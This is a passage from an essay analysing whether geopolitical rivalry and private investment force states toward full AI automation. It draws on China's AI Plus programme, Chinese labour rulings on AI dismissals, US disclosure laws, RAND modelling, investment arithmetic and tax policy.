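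When the delay ended, Japan had to accept trade treaties on unfavourable terms. It still became a great power within about fifty years, despite having missed the first century of industrialisation. A state that held back from automation might likewise be able to adopt it later, though it would have less time to do so if its rivals' AI systems improved themselves faster than a latecomer could copy them.

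### What a growth gap does to the slower state

Perry's ships came from an economy that had been growing faster than Japan's for decades. Such a gap can open quickly. Suppose two states start with equal output. One automates and grows at 10% a year, while the other restricts automation and grows at 2%. After 20 years the first state's output has multiplied by 1.10²⁰, or about 6.7, and the second's by 1.02²⁰, or about 1.5. The first economy is about 4.5 times as large as the second.

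The slower state is not poorer than it was. Its output has risen by nearly half, and if its population has not grown, its people live better than before. Its problem is that military strength is relative. Suppose that the faster state spends 3% of its output on its armed forces and that the slower one wants to match that budget:

| Years | Faster economy relative to slower | Share of output the slower state must spend to match |
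|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 times | 6% |
| 20 | 4.5 times | 14% |
| 30 | 9.6 times | 29% |
| 40 | 20.5 times | 62% |

After about 46 years, matching the budget would take everything the slower state produces. The Soviet Union gives some idea of how long a country can sustain heavy military spending. Western estimates put its military spending in the 1980s at around 15% of output, close to the figure for year 20. It kept pace with the United States in nuclear weapons for decades before it broke up.

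A large state can also wait much longer than a small one before a rival overtakes it. If the slower state began with ten times its rival's output, it would still be more than twice as large after 20 years, and the rival would need about 30 years to overtake it.

Between 1990 and 2010 China's economy grew at about 10% a year and Japan's at about 1%. China overtook Japan in total output but did not conquer it or force it to copy China's economy. Japan relied on its alliance with the United States, and in 2022 its government decided to raise military spending to about 2% of output. Japan is an imperfect parallel for a state that refuses a technology, since it never refused one and was much richer per person than China to begin with. But its case shows that a state can grow far more slowly than a rival for twenty years and respond by relying on an ally and spending more on defence.

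The calculation also assumes that a country would grow 10% a year with full automation and 2% if it held back. If the rates were really 4% and 2%, the faster economy would be only about 1.5 times as large as the slower one after 20 years, and few governments would feel forced to act.

### Do states that fall behind still disappear?

In Dafoe's theory, a group that refuses a useful technology ultimately risks having its resources seized by a stronger group. Such seizures have become much rarer. Tanisha Fazal recounts in *State Death* (2007) that about half the countries on a world map in 1816 no longer exist. Since 1945, however, conquerors have almost never eliminated a recognised state. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a US-led coalition restored it within months. Fazal attributes much of the change to a norm against conquest, which the United States had the power and the interest to uphold.

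Fazal also found that buffer states, which lay between two rivals, were the most likely to die. Poland, which its neighbours partitioned out of existence in the eighteenth century, is the classic example. Location often mattered more than backwardness, so selection among states favours better technology less reliably than the theory requires.

Poor countries now routinely survive beside rich ones. Income per person in the United States is several times that of Mexico, yet nobody expects the United States to annex Mexico. Dafoe grants that military competition has declined a great deal and that this can weaken the higher levels of selection. But he points out that warnings about national security still move governments to reform.

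Nuclear weapons may protect a state that falls behind even if the norm against conquest fails. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin doubts that Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, designs its cities or sets its housing policy out of fear of invasion. North Korea is a more extreme case, because its income per person is roughly a thirtieth of South Korea's, yet its small nuclear arsenal makes an invasion extremely dangerous. Nuclear weapons only partly explain its survival, because it had Chinese support and artillery within range of Seoul, and had survived for decades before its first nuclear test in 2006.

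Nuclear weapons can protect a state that is slow to automate, but only nine states have them, and the rest depend on allies or on the restraint of others. AI could also weaken deterrence if it helped an attacker find submarines and mobile launchers or shoot down the missiles that survived a first strike. A slow state would then have to keep up in those particular technologies, whether or not it automated its offices and shops.

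A state can also lose to its rivals without being conquered. More than two and a half million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. After the border opened in 1989, the state joined its richer neighbour within a year, without a war. Great powers can replace a weak country's government without annexing land, and a norm against conquest does little to stop investors and skilled workers from leaving. A state that refuses automation today is more likely to face these threats than conquest. They are slower than invasion, and they depend on whether its people would rather live elsewhere.

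East Germans left for higher wages and more freedom. Migrants with the same motives might prefer a state that automated more slowly if full automation made its rival rich but left most people there without wages, influence or a share of the wealth.

### Military AI and the rest of the economy

Rivalry could force a state to have the best military AI without forcing it to automate civilian work such as childcare. The Soviet Union built advanced missiles while its factories and shops lagged badly behind those of the West. A government could try something similar by automating its armed forces and weapons plants while restricting automation elsewhere.

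In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, strengthens a country mainly through wide use across many industries, which takes decades. He argues that this matters more than inventing the technology first or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine production through its economy, with the help of a large supply of ordinary engineers. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States used computers more widely and kept its lead.

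Armies eventually benefit when a technology spreads through the civilian economy. Cheap electricity made large-scale aluminium smelting possible, and the aluminium went into warplanes. A country with few electrified factories could not have made up for the shortage by wiring its barracks. Applied to AI, the argument implies that a state needs automated mines, chip plants, laboratories and transport, along with the tax revenue from a productive economy. This gives states a much stronger reason to automate the civilian economy than the need for better weapons alone.

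Ding's evidence comes from a few industrial revolutions and concerns which country led the world economy, which is much harder to achieve than survival. It also supports only wide adoption, not the complete adoption that full automation requires. For example, the United States overtook Britain without having to mechanise its courts.

Suppose a third state starts at the same size as the two in the growth example. It automates the activities that produce 80% of its output, and these grow at 10% a year. It keeps people in the remaining 20%, which might include schools, courts and care for the old, and this part grows at 2% a year. After 20 years its output has multiplied by about 5.7, compared with 6.7 for the state that automates everything and 1.5 for the one that holds back. If the leader spends 3% of its output on its military, the third state could match that budget by spending about 3.6%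 of its own.

Many governments could afford that, and some already pay a larger premium to protect their farmers. But the estimate assumes that the protected services don't hold up the rest of the economy. If human judges took years to settle disputes over every new power station, growth in the automated 80% would slow too, and the pressure to replace the judges would rise.

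## How China and the United States treat automation in practice

China and the United States lead the world in AI, and politicians in each country cite the other as a reason to hurry. Both governments promote AI, but Chinese authorities have also penalised some dismissals and held back some machines, while American governments have done little more than ask employers to report AI layoffs. China's restrictions conflict with a strict version of Dafoe's theory, which implies that rivalry would override every other concern and lead both governments to push employers to replace workers wherever a machine could do the job.

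### China's AI Plus programme

In August 2025 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, launched AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through industry, consumption, public services and government. Its best-known targets, set out in *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (State Council, 2025), are penetration rates for smart devices and AI agents of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. *The Political Limits of China’s AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) instead describes these as targets for AI adoption in key sectors. The plan does call for "broad and deep integration" of AI with six key fields by 2027, but it puts no number on that goal. An office where every clerk uses an AI agent would presumably count towards the 90%, so China could reach its target without replacing any clerks.

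Chinese industrial firms are adopting AI quickly. *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (Chan and Fu, 2026) cites a finding by the market research firm IDC that 47.5% of them said they used AI models and agents in 2025, up from 9.6% a year earlier. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) gives a lower official figure of just over 30% of manufacturers with revenue of at least 20 million yuan. The push for adoption has since continued with the industry ministry's (MIIT) *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, which covers the use of large models and agents in aerospace, semiconductors and drug making.

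Rivalry with the United States is one of China's motives for automating, but its aging population would give it reason to automate even without a rival. By 2050, China is likely to have fewer than two working-age adults for each retired person, compared with more than 2.5 in the United States.

When the State Council launched its AI Plus plan, it instructed officials to assess the employment risks of AI applications and to steer innovation towards uses that create work. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that Hunan Province repeated the instruction in its own plan that October.

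### The dismissals of Liu and Zhou

A technology company in Beijing dismissed Liu, who collected map data, after automating the work. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract when a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes it impossible to carry out, and the company argued that AI was such a change. An arbitration panel disagreed. According to Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss*, the panel held that a major change has to be unforeseeable, like a natural disaster or a new government policy. It ordered the company to pay 791,815 yuan (about $114,000). Beijing's labour bureau published the decision as a model case in December 2025, and the authorities added that employers should first try to amend the contract, retrain the worker or find them another post.

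The panel accepted that the company had adopted AI to stay competitive, but treated this as a voluntary decision whose risks the company could not pass on to its employee. Writers who think full automation is inevitable would say that competition left the company no choice. The two views are partly compatible, because a firm can be under heavy pressure to automate and still be the one that should pay for it.

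Zhou's case went further through the legal system. He supervised quality at a technology company in Hangzhou, where he checked the output of language models for 25,000 yuan a month. According to eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, AI took over the job and the company offered Zhou a lower post at 15,000 yuan, a 40% cut. When he refused, it dismissed him and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation. Zhou asked for more and won at arbitration. The company then lost in a district court and again on appeal.

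The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published the case in April 2026, reasoned that a major change typically means an event such as a merger or relocation. It found that the company had not shown that Zhou's contract was impossible to perform, and that a post with such a large pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. In a separate statement, reported in *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026), the court said that companies may not unilaterally dismiss staff or cut their pay because of technological progress.

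Both decisions make it more expensive to dismiss a worker replaced by AI, but neither stops a company from using AI. Zhou turned down compensation worth about twelve and a half months of his salary. By no longer paying that salary, a company would recover the money in just over a year, plus the time needed to cover the cost of the software. Even if the compensation were doubled, the company would be ahead after about two years. A penalty of this size deters employers who would save only a little by automating, but it only delays those who would save a whole salary every year.

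Employers also have ways around the rulings. They can leave posts empty when people resign, hire on short contracts or use agency workers. China's Labour Contract Law also allows mass layoffs after a major technological innovation, provided the employer has first tried to change the contracts, consulted the staff and reported its plan to the authorities. Many workers never bring a case, partly because they fear an arbitration record will put off future employers. Stephen G. cites the sociologist Ching Kwan Lee, who argues that local officials have a conflict of interest because Beijing expects them to enforce labour law while they are also responsible for attracting business.

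Neither decision formally binds other courts, although a lawyer told Stephen G. that the Beijing case could influence arbitrators in other provinces. Dismissals have continued. Chan and Fu describe a programmer in Beijing, Fei Zhaojun, whose boss asked whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later, Fei and about 160 colleagues lost their jobs.

The law on dismissal is even less help to people who work from one project to the next, because a studio that makes its next series with AI can avoid hiring a film crew without dismissing anyone. The number of live-action short dramas made for mobile phones fell by about 75% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, as producers turned to AI.

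### Robotaxis in Wuhan

In mid-2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned the city to restrict Apollo Go, a driverless taxi service run by the technology company Baidu, and the dispute spread across Chinese social media. Scanlon reports that the authorities then froze Baidu's approvals for new vehicles and its expansion into more cities for several months. An industry representative also told Scanlon that Meituan, China's largest food delivery platform, had limited its use of driverless delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect its millions of couriers. That claim comes from one unnamed person, but it is consistent with the government's earlier behaviour. After a magazine exposed couriers' working conditions in 2020, regulators made the platforms relax their time limits in 2021.

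The Wuhan freeze is better evidence of restraint than the court cases, because it kept machines off the road instead of making their owners pay for dismissing workers. It also hurt China's position in the technology race, since Chinese and American companies compete directly in driverless cars. However, it lasted only months, and the workers it protected were numerous, visible and already protesting. Chinese technology companies have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI, and the authorities have not frozen the use of coding tools in response. Officials may be reacting more to the risk of protest than to the number of jobs lost.

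### The guidelines of October 2026

On 23 October 2026 the State Council published guidelines on AI and employment, with 18 tasks for local governments and ministries. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) describes them as a shift from dealing with layoffs afterwards to limiting them beforehand. Officials are to favour AI in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. In labour-intensive industries, they are to manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of its use (translation from Yicai Global, *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*, 2026).

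How much this restrains anyone depends on the wording, which Yicai's *国办：拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间* (2026) reproduces in full:

| Measure | Force |
|---|---|
| Assessing job risks when reviewing AI projects that could cause heavy job losses, in fields where the state controls market entry | Required |
| Assessing job risks in other fields | Required, but "in light of actual conditions" |
| Managing the use of AI in labour-intensive industries | A general instruction without limits or dates |
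| Telling workers in advance about large AI rollouts and helping them find new posts | Encouraged |
| A buffer period for workers who would lose their jobs | Firms encouraged to explore it |

The strongest measure probably covers services such as robotaxis, which need a permit. Even for these, the guidelines call on officials to support the workers when a project would destroy many jobs, but not to reject the project, so a province could approve every project and still comply.

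Vague wording matters less in China than it would in a country where officials act only on explicit legal powers. Local authorities evidently did not need these guidelines to stop a rollout, since the Wuhan freeze came two years earlier. Mayors can now cite the State Council's guidelines to justify delaying a driverless bus line or to attract an AI company, because the document also calls for deeper implementation of AI Plus and cheaper AI for small firms. Some Chinese officials would go further. Lü Guoquan of the national trade union federation has suggested two measures that the State Council did not adopt: barring firms from replacing more than 30% of the workers in any one position, and charging an extra tax of 0.5% to 3% to fund unemployment benefits.

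How the guidelines work in practice may depend on funding. Between 2016 and 2020 the central government went ahead with coal closures and, to limit unrest, set aside 100 billion yuan for an estimated 1.3 million workers who lost their jobs, about 77,000 yuan each. In the mining city of Wuhai, early retirement, severance pay and new chemical plants prevented unrest, and no petitions were reported. Many local governments are now too deep in debt to repeat this on the scale that AI might require, and the guidelines include no dedicated funding for buffer periods. If officials cannot afford to compensate workers, slowing automation becomes a more attractive way to avoid protests.

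It is too early to measure the effect of the guidelines. Industrial AI use rose to 47.5% after the Wuhan freeze, so the freeze did not discourage companies in general from using AI. But the figure is for 2025, before the Hangzhou ruling and the guidelines, and it counts firms that use AI, whether or not they have replaced any workers.

### The China race in American policy

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*, presents AI as a contest for global dominance. It directs federal agencies to remove rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding some federal funds. It also calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry, since sectors such as healthcare have been slow to adopt AI. For workers, the plan offers retraining and more research on AI's effects on jobs. It contains nothing that would stop an employer from replacing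 workers with AI, although the administration said that AI would complement American workers, not replace them.

Lobbyists use the race to argue for faster automation as well as for lighter regulation. *A Time to Act* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes technology, blames America's low use of robots on its lack of a national robotics strategy, which China has. It welcomes a 2025 tax change that lets firms deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. With a corporate tax rate of 21%, a profitable firm that buys a robot for $100,000 saves $21,000 in tax that year, instead of waiting several years for part of the saving. Firms could always deduct wages immediately, so the change removed a tax disadvantage of buying machines. Employers still pay a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages but no comparable tax on robots.

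Congress does not always accept the argument that the United States must race China on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters had defended partly as a way to stay ahead of China. Supporters of federal control have since tried again with a June 2026 House draft that would override state AI laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

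Congress has been no quicker to regulate AI itself. In September some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterm elections concerned electricity costs. Around the end of September, President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced that they had made a "morally binding" agreement on AI safety, according to Maxwell's *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026).

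### American measures on AI layoffs

California has gone further than the federal government. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951, which requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation has caused a mass layoff, relocation or closure. The law takes effect in 2027, and the state will publish a quarterly summary of these job losses. *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, by Littler, a law firm that represents employers, says that SB 951 leaves the existing 60-day notice period, penalties and coverage thresholds unchanged. Those thresholds generally exclude layoffs of fewer than 50 people within 30 days, so a company that replaces its staff a few at a time does not have to report the losses.

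Newsom also signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. The act still allows a human manager to replace a whole department with software.

Since 2025 New York has also asked employers to state on layoff notices whether the cuts are related to AI, and Connecticut introduced a similar requirement in October 2026. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that no New York employer cited AI on a notice in the year after the change. Yet employers nationwide cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 21% of the total, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas.

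Employers may have reasons to describe the same layoffs differently to different audiences. Brookings notes that critics suspect some technology companies of "AI washing", or trying to impress investors by blaming AI for cuts that correct earlier overhiring. Blaming AI on an official form offers no such benefit and could attract regulators. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

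At the federal level, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. Congress had passed neither version by early December.

These measures may still matter later. If California's summaries showed large losses in one occupation, workers in that occupation would have better evidence for demanding protection. For now, employers can comply without slowing automation. Stronger American restraints, such as rules on driverless vehicles and union contracts at ports, cover only particular industries.

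### Rivalry against the fear of unrest

One reading of this record is that competition takes priority over employment whenever the two conflict. China's government has set numerical targets and deadlines for the spread of AI but none for the protection of jobs. The Wuhan freeze ended within months, the rulings cost employers a sum they can recover, and American laws require little beyond disclosure.

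Scanlon gives reasons to doubt this reading in China's case. The Communist Party's hold on power depends partly on rising living standards, and unemployment among people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, reached 18.9% in August 2025. Local officials are also surprisingly responsive to complaints. In field experiments, they answered 36% of citizens' queries, compared with 22% in the United States. In June 2026 the State Council ordered the tracking of jobs that AI creates and destroys, as The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs* reports. Scanlon concludes that China may be less able to adopt disruptive AI than many in Washington assume, though whether employment fears will slow it down "remains to be seen".

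The fear of unrest is real, but there is little evidence that it is as strong a force as rivalry. The clearest cases of restraint concern taxis and food delivery. Foreign companies cannot undercut a taxi ride in Wuhan from abroad, so China gives up less by delaying robotaxis than it would by delaying automated chip plants. A decision to protect jobs in an export industry that was losing customers to automated foreign rivals would be much stronger evidence. The October guidelines could lead to such a decision, since they cover labour-intensive industries, which include clothing factories, but so far there is no sign of one.

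The balance could also shift as more people lose their jobs, because unrest may become a greater threat. Laid-off programmers are now a small minority, and Chan and Fu quote an analyst who sees far less hostility to AI in China than elsewhere. If machines replaced a quarter of the workforce within a few years, the government would face a much larger group with little to lose.

Even if the Chinese government feared unrest over job losses, it would not have to save the jobs. Cai Fang, a leading Chinese labour economist, expects AI to replace more and more human work until it can do all of it. He proposes higher social spending, perhaps a universal basic income, and subsidies for low-productivity work such as the performing arts. If people without jobs would accept an income instead, fear of unrest would lead to a larger welfare state without slowing automation. If they also wanted status and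 something to do, the government would have to keep some human jobs that machines could do more cheaply.

### What RAND's models imply for a government in a race

The conflict between rivalry and employment would be less severe if a country could compete without replacing workers as fast as possible. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined this with an economic model that separates two kinds of automation. Horizontal automation gives machines tasks that people now do, while vertical automation improves machines at tasks they already perform. In a warehouse where robots move boxes and people pack them, making the robots faster is vertical automation, and replacing the packers with machines is horizontal automation.

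Sytsma tested 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives for the two kinds across thousands of possible futures. The futures differed in how fast automation spread, how much it raised productivity and how heavily tasks depended on one another. Since nobody knows which future will occur, Sytsma looked for policies that did well in many of them. The measures included regret, the gap between a policy's result and the best result available in the same future, and robustness, the probability of reaching a goal across the futures.

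To illustrate these measures with invented figures, suppose policy A brings 5% growth if automation spreads quickly but 1% if it spreads slowly, while policy B brings 4% and 3%. A's regret is zero if automation spreads quickly and 2 points if it spreads slowly. B's regret is 1 point in the fast case and zero in the slow one, so its largest regret is smaller than A's. If the goal is growth of at least 3%, B meets it in both cases and A only in the fast one. A government that was sure automation would spread quickly would choose A, but an uncertain one has good reason to choose B.

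Whatever the goal, the best-performing policy packages all included strong incentives for vertical automation. The right policy on horizontal automation depended on how hard new tasks were to automate and how quickly automation spread on its own. Sytsma suggests that a government that wants to keep growth at or above its historical rate while managing inequality should strongly support vertical automation and moderately limit horizontal automation.

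This weakens the claim that a country has to replace its workers to keep growing. Like Sytsma's recommendation, China's guidelines promote AI selectively, but they select by whether workers are scarce, while Sytsma selects by whether machines already do the task. Sytsma's distinction would be difficult to apply, because one software update can both speed up an automated process and remove the last people who check it. Sytsma therefore calls for better ways to measure the two kinds of automation.

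The results are less reassuring for a government that wants its country to lead the world economy. Matching historical growth may not be enough if a rival is growing much faster, and the study found fewer ways to grow fast enough to change which country leads. Such growth required increasingly specific technological conditions and policies, even when the government accepted more inequality.

A companion study, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), supports the case for haste more directly. It compares a world of autonomous AI agents with one where AI remains a tool. Economies in which agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce had a growth advantage of at least 25 percentage points by 2045. On average, forgoing agents until then would make sense only if it brought other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. Spread evenly over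 twenty years, that is 6% to 14% of that GDP each year, which few governments would willingly give up.

But these gains come from agents that do research, and researchers are a small share of any country's workers. A government could automate its laboratories to compete and still protect taxi drivers. If Ding is right about wide adoption, though, it would also have to automate the factories and mines that turn discoveries into output.

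## How private investment pushes toward automation

China and the United States can encourage automation, but private companies and their investors pay for most of it. Investors buy shares in AI companies or lend them money. The companies spend this money on chips, data centres and training models, and then need customers. Employers buy AI either to replace some of their workers or to help their workers produce more.

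Software that replaces workers is often easier to sell than software that assists them, because the buyer saves their wages. If a clerk costs a firm $60,000 a year, software that does the whole job is worth up to $60,000 a year to the firm. Software that helps the clerk process 10% more orders is worth only the profit on those extra orders, and nothing if no extra orders arrive. Software that assists workers can still be worth more in some jobs. A tool that helps an engineer design a much better product could earn a firm many times the engineer's salary.

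When the founders of Mechanize launched the company, they described its potential market as the roughly $60 trillion a year that workers earn worldwide. According to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026), the venture capitalist Alex Brunicki thinks the market for a product that writes code from start to finish is "essentially the labor market for that work output". But a company's potential market is a poor guide to its revenue. In 2019 Uber estimated its potential market at $6 trillion by counting all travel by private car and public transport. Five years later its revenue was about $44 billion, less than 1% of that. Brunicki also warned that cheaper models built on open-source systems could take much of Anthropic's market share. Employers might then replace many workers while the investors who paid for the technology earned little.

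### Spending, borrowing and revenue in late 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined forecasts for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion, and thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Much of this spending, but not all, is on AI. About a third of Amazon's spending in the quarter went to parts of the company other than its cloud business.

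The four companies long paid for such projects out of their own earnings, but this is becoming harder. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Outside investors are filling some of the gap. In June Google announced plans to raise $80 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Meta is paying only a fifth of the $41 billion cost of new data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will rent.

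Revenue is growing quickly too. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which extrapolates recent sales to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*), and OpenAI's was $50 billion (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Their combined figure was about $131 billion, up from the $30 billion that You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, give for the start of the year.

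In October, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, reporting a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the company had to record a loss because it had issued notes that convert into shares, and the shares became more valuable. The company still had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

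Anthropic is under more pressure from its $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. It expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year, which is well above its current revenue. To pay for it, Anthropic has to find many more customers or persuade existing ones to give AI much more of their work.

### How much of the wage bill investors need

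Suppose investors put $1 trillion into AI and want it back over five years with a return of 10% a year. The equal annual payment that achieves this is

$1 trillion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) ≈ $264 billion.

If half of the AI companies' revenue goes on running costs such as electricity and staff, they need twice as much revenue, or $528 billion a year.

The International Labour Organization estimates that workers received 52.4% of world income in 2024. World output that year was about $111 trillion, so labour income, including that of the self-employed, was roughly $58 trillion. The $528 billion is 0.9% of that.

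One trillion dollars is not enough for long, because chips wear out or become obsolete and AI companies keep building. If investors put in $1 trillion every year, by the sixth year the companies are repaying five earlier investments and need five times as much revenue as they would to repay one. Employers will also want to keep part of what they save on wages. If they pay AI companies half of those savings, AI has to replace two dollars of wages for every dollar of revenue.

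| | $1 trillion once | $1 trillion every year |
|---|---|---|
| Annual payments to investors | $264 billion | $1.32 trillion |
| Revenue needed | $528 billion | $2.64 trillion |
| Revenue as a share of world labour income | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Wages to replace if employers pay half of what they save | 1.8% | 9.1% |

Even in the most demanding case, investors need AI to replace less than a tenth of world wages. Replacing that much within a few years would be a severe shock, but it is very far from full automation.

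AI companies could also earn the money without replacing anyone. If 440 million workers each used a $100-a-month tool, the revenue would be $528 billion a year. Raising that to $2.64 trillion would require a price of $500 a month, or $6,000 a year. An employer could justify that for a worker who costs $60,000 a year if the tool made the worker more than 10% more productive and there was demand for the extra output. But 440 million people is most of the workforce of the rich countries, so tools that assist workers would probably not support investment on this scale by themselves. Advertising and sales to consumers would add some revenue.

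On a much more cautious forecast of what AI can do, many investors would lose money. The Nobel laureate economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to be able to take over less than 5% of work in the next ten years, according to 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作* (2026), a Chinese version of an essay he published in July. Five per cent of world labour income is $2.9 trillion. If replacing workers were their only source of revenue, AI companies investing $1 trillion a year would have to collect about nine-tenths of the wages saved, which would give employers little reason to replace workers.

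Revenue has grown fast enough to make that forecast look too low. Anthropic and OpenAI now earn $131 billion, which is a quarter of the smaller target of $528 billion and a twentieth of the larger target of $2.64 trillion. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by about 25% between the end of July and the end of October. If both companies grew at that pace, they would reach the smaller target in about a year and a half and the larger one in about three and a half years. Their revenue would have to more than double each year, however, and You and Bye note that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year.

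The calculation shows that investors can recover their money without full automation, but they would not stop investing at that point. They judge each new project by what it will earn, so they will keep paying to automate tasks as long as the return beats what they could get elsewhere. For the same reason, they will not pay for a robot that does a welder's job at five times the cost of a welder. Investment pushes an economy to automate whatever is profitable, which means full automation only if machines become cheaper than people for every task.

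### Directed technical change

Investors and inventors can influence which tasks are automated. According to the theory of directed technical change, research goes where it promises the most profit, so wages, prices and taxes affect what people invent. For example, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries whose populations are aging faster, and which are therefore running short of middle-aged factory workers, adopt more industrial robots. Aging accounts for about a third of the differences in robot adoption between countries.

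In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Acemoglu and Restrepo apply the theory to the whole economy. Researchers can either automate existing tasks or create new ones in which people have an advantage. Automation may push wages down, and lower wages make further automation less profitable. Suppose a worker costs $20 an hour and a machine that does the same work costs $12, a saving of $8. If automation elsewhere lowers the wage to $14, the machine saves only $2, and inventing new work for people becomes more attractive. So an economy can keep automating tasks for a very long time without running out of work for people.

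But a fall in wages may not be enough to stop automation. If the machine costs $1 an hour and the wage falls to $14, the machine still saves $13 an hour. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that if capital is cheap enough compared with labour in the long run, nobody has enough reason to create new tasks and the economy automates everything. In their model, whether this happens depends on how cheap machines become and how good people are at new kinds of work.

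Acemoglu and Restrepo think the United States has leaned too far towards automation. In *The wrong kind of AI?* (2020), they blame this bias for stagnant demand for labour, rising inequality and slower productivity growth. One cause is that an employer deciding whether to buy a machine has no financial reason to consider some of the benefits of employment. A person with a job may be happier and contribute more to the community, as MIT Sloan explains in a summary of their work.

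Acemoglu's July essay adds four causes of the push toward automation from within the AI industry. Large technology companies make their money from advertising and from selling software to corporations. A few of them dominate the market, which makes it hard for newcomers with other ideas to compete. Many of their leaders are committed to building machines that surpass people, and many underestimate what ordinary workers can do. None of these causes is permanent. A new company with a better business model could weaken the first two, and experience could change the last two, which are beliefs.

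### The tax advantage of machines

US taxes also favour machines over labour. Over the past forty years, the United States has taxed labour at more than 25%, counting payroll and income taxes. In *The Post-COVID World, Inequality and Automation*, Acemoglu (2021) compares this with the tax rate on equipment and software, which fell from about 15% around 2000 to less than 5% in many cases. The labour estimates come from his work with Restrepo and Andrea Manera.

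Much of the fall came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of equipment sooner. In 2023 the largest of these allowances began to shrink by a fifth of the purchase price each year, which would have raised the tax on machines again. The 2025 tax change that ITIF welcomed made the full deduction permanent. It also let companies immediately deduct the cost of domestic research, including software development.

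A full deduction can remove the tax on an ordinary investment. Suppose a firm buys a machine for $100 and earns $110 from it a year later, a return of 10%. With a corporate tax rate of 21%, the deduction saves $21, so the machine costs the firm $79. The tax then takes 21% of the $110 and leaves $86.90, which is still 10% more than $79. The government has in effect paid 21% of the price in exchange for 21% of the proceeds. If the firm borrowed the money, it can usually deduct the interest too, so the tax system ends up subsidizing the investment.

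Payroll and income taxes add to the cost of employing someone. Consider a worker who would do a job for $30 an hour after tax and a machine that does it for $35. Without taxes, the worker would be cheaper and the employer would keep them. If taxes take 25% of what the employer pays, the worker costs $40 an hour and the employer buys the machine.

Taxing labour more heavily than capital affects only jobs in which people and machines cost about the same. An employer would buy a much cheaper machine, such as one costing $5 an hour, even if the tax rates were equal. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate that moving from the American tax system of the 2010s to the best possible rates on labour and capital would raise employment by about 4%. If that reform were impossible, they find that a smaller one would work better alongside a tax on automation. A 4% gain would mean millions of jobs, but it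 also suggests that tax policy explains only a small part of the pressure to automate, and that equal rates would delay much of the remaining automation without preventing it.

### The case for steering innovation

Governments could direct research towards technologies that increase the demand for workers. In *Steering Technological Progress*, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that if a government could compensate everyone who lost from a new technology at no cost, it should encourage whatever raised output most and share out the gains. Real governments cannot do this, because taxes discourage some useful activity and benefits miss some of the people who need them. It can then be better to accept slightly lower output in exchange for technologies that raise the wages of poorer workers.

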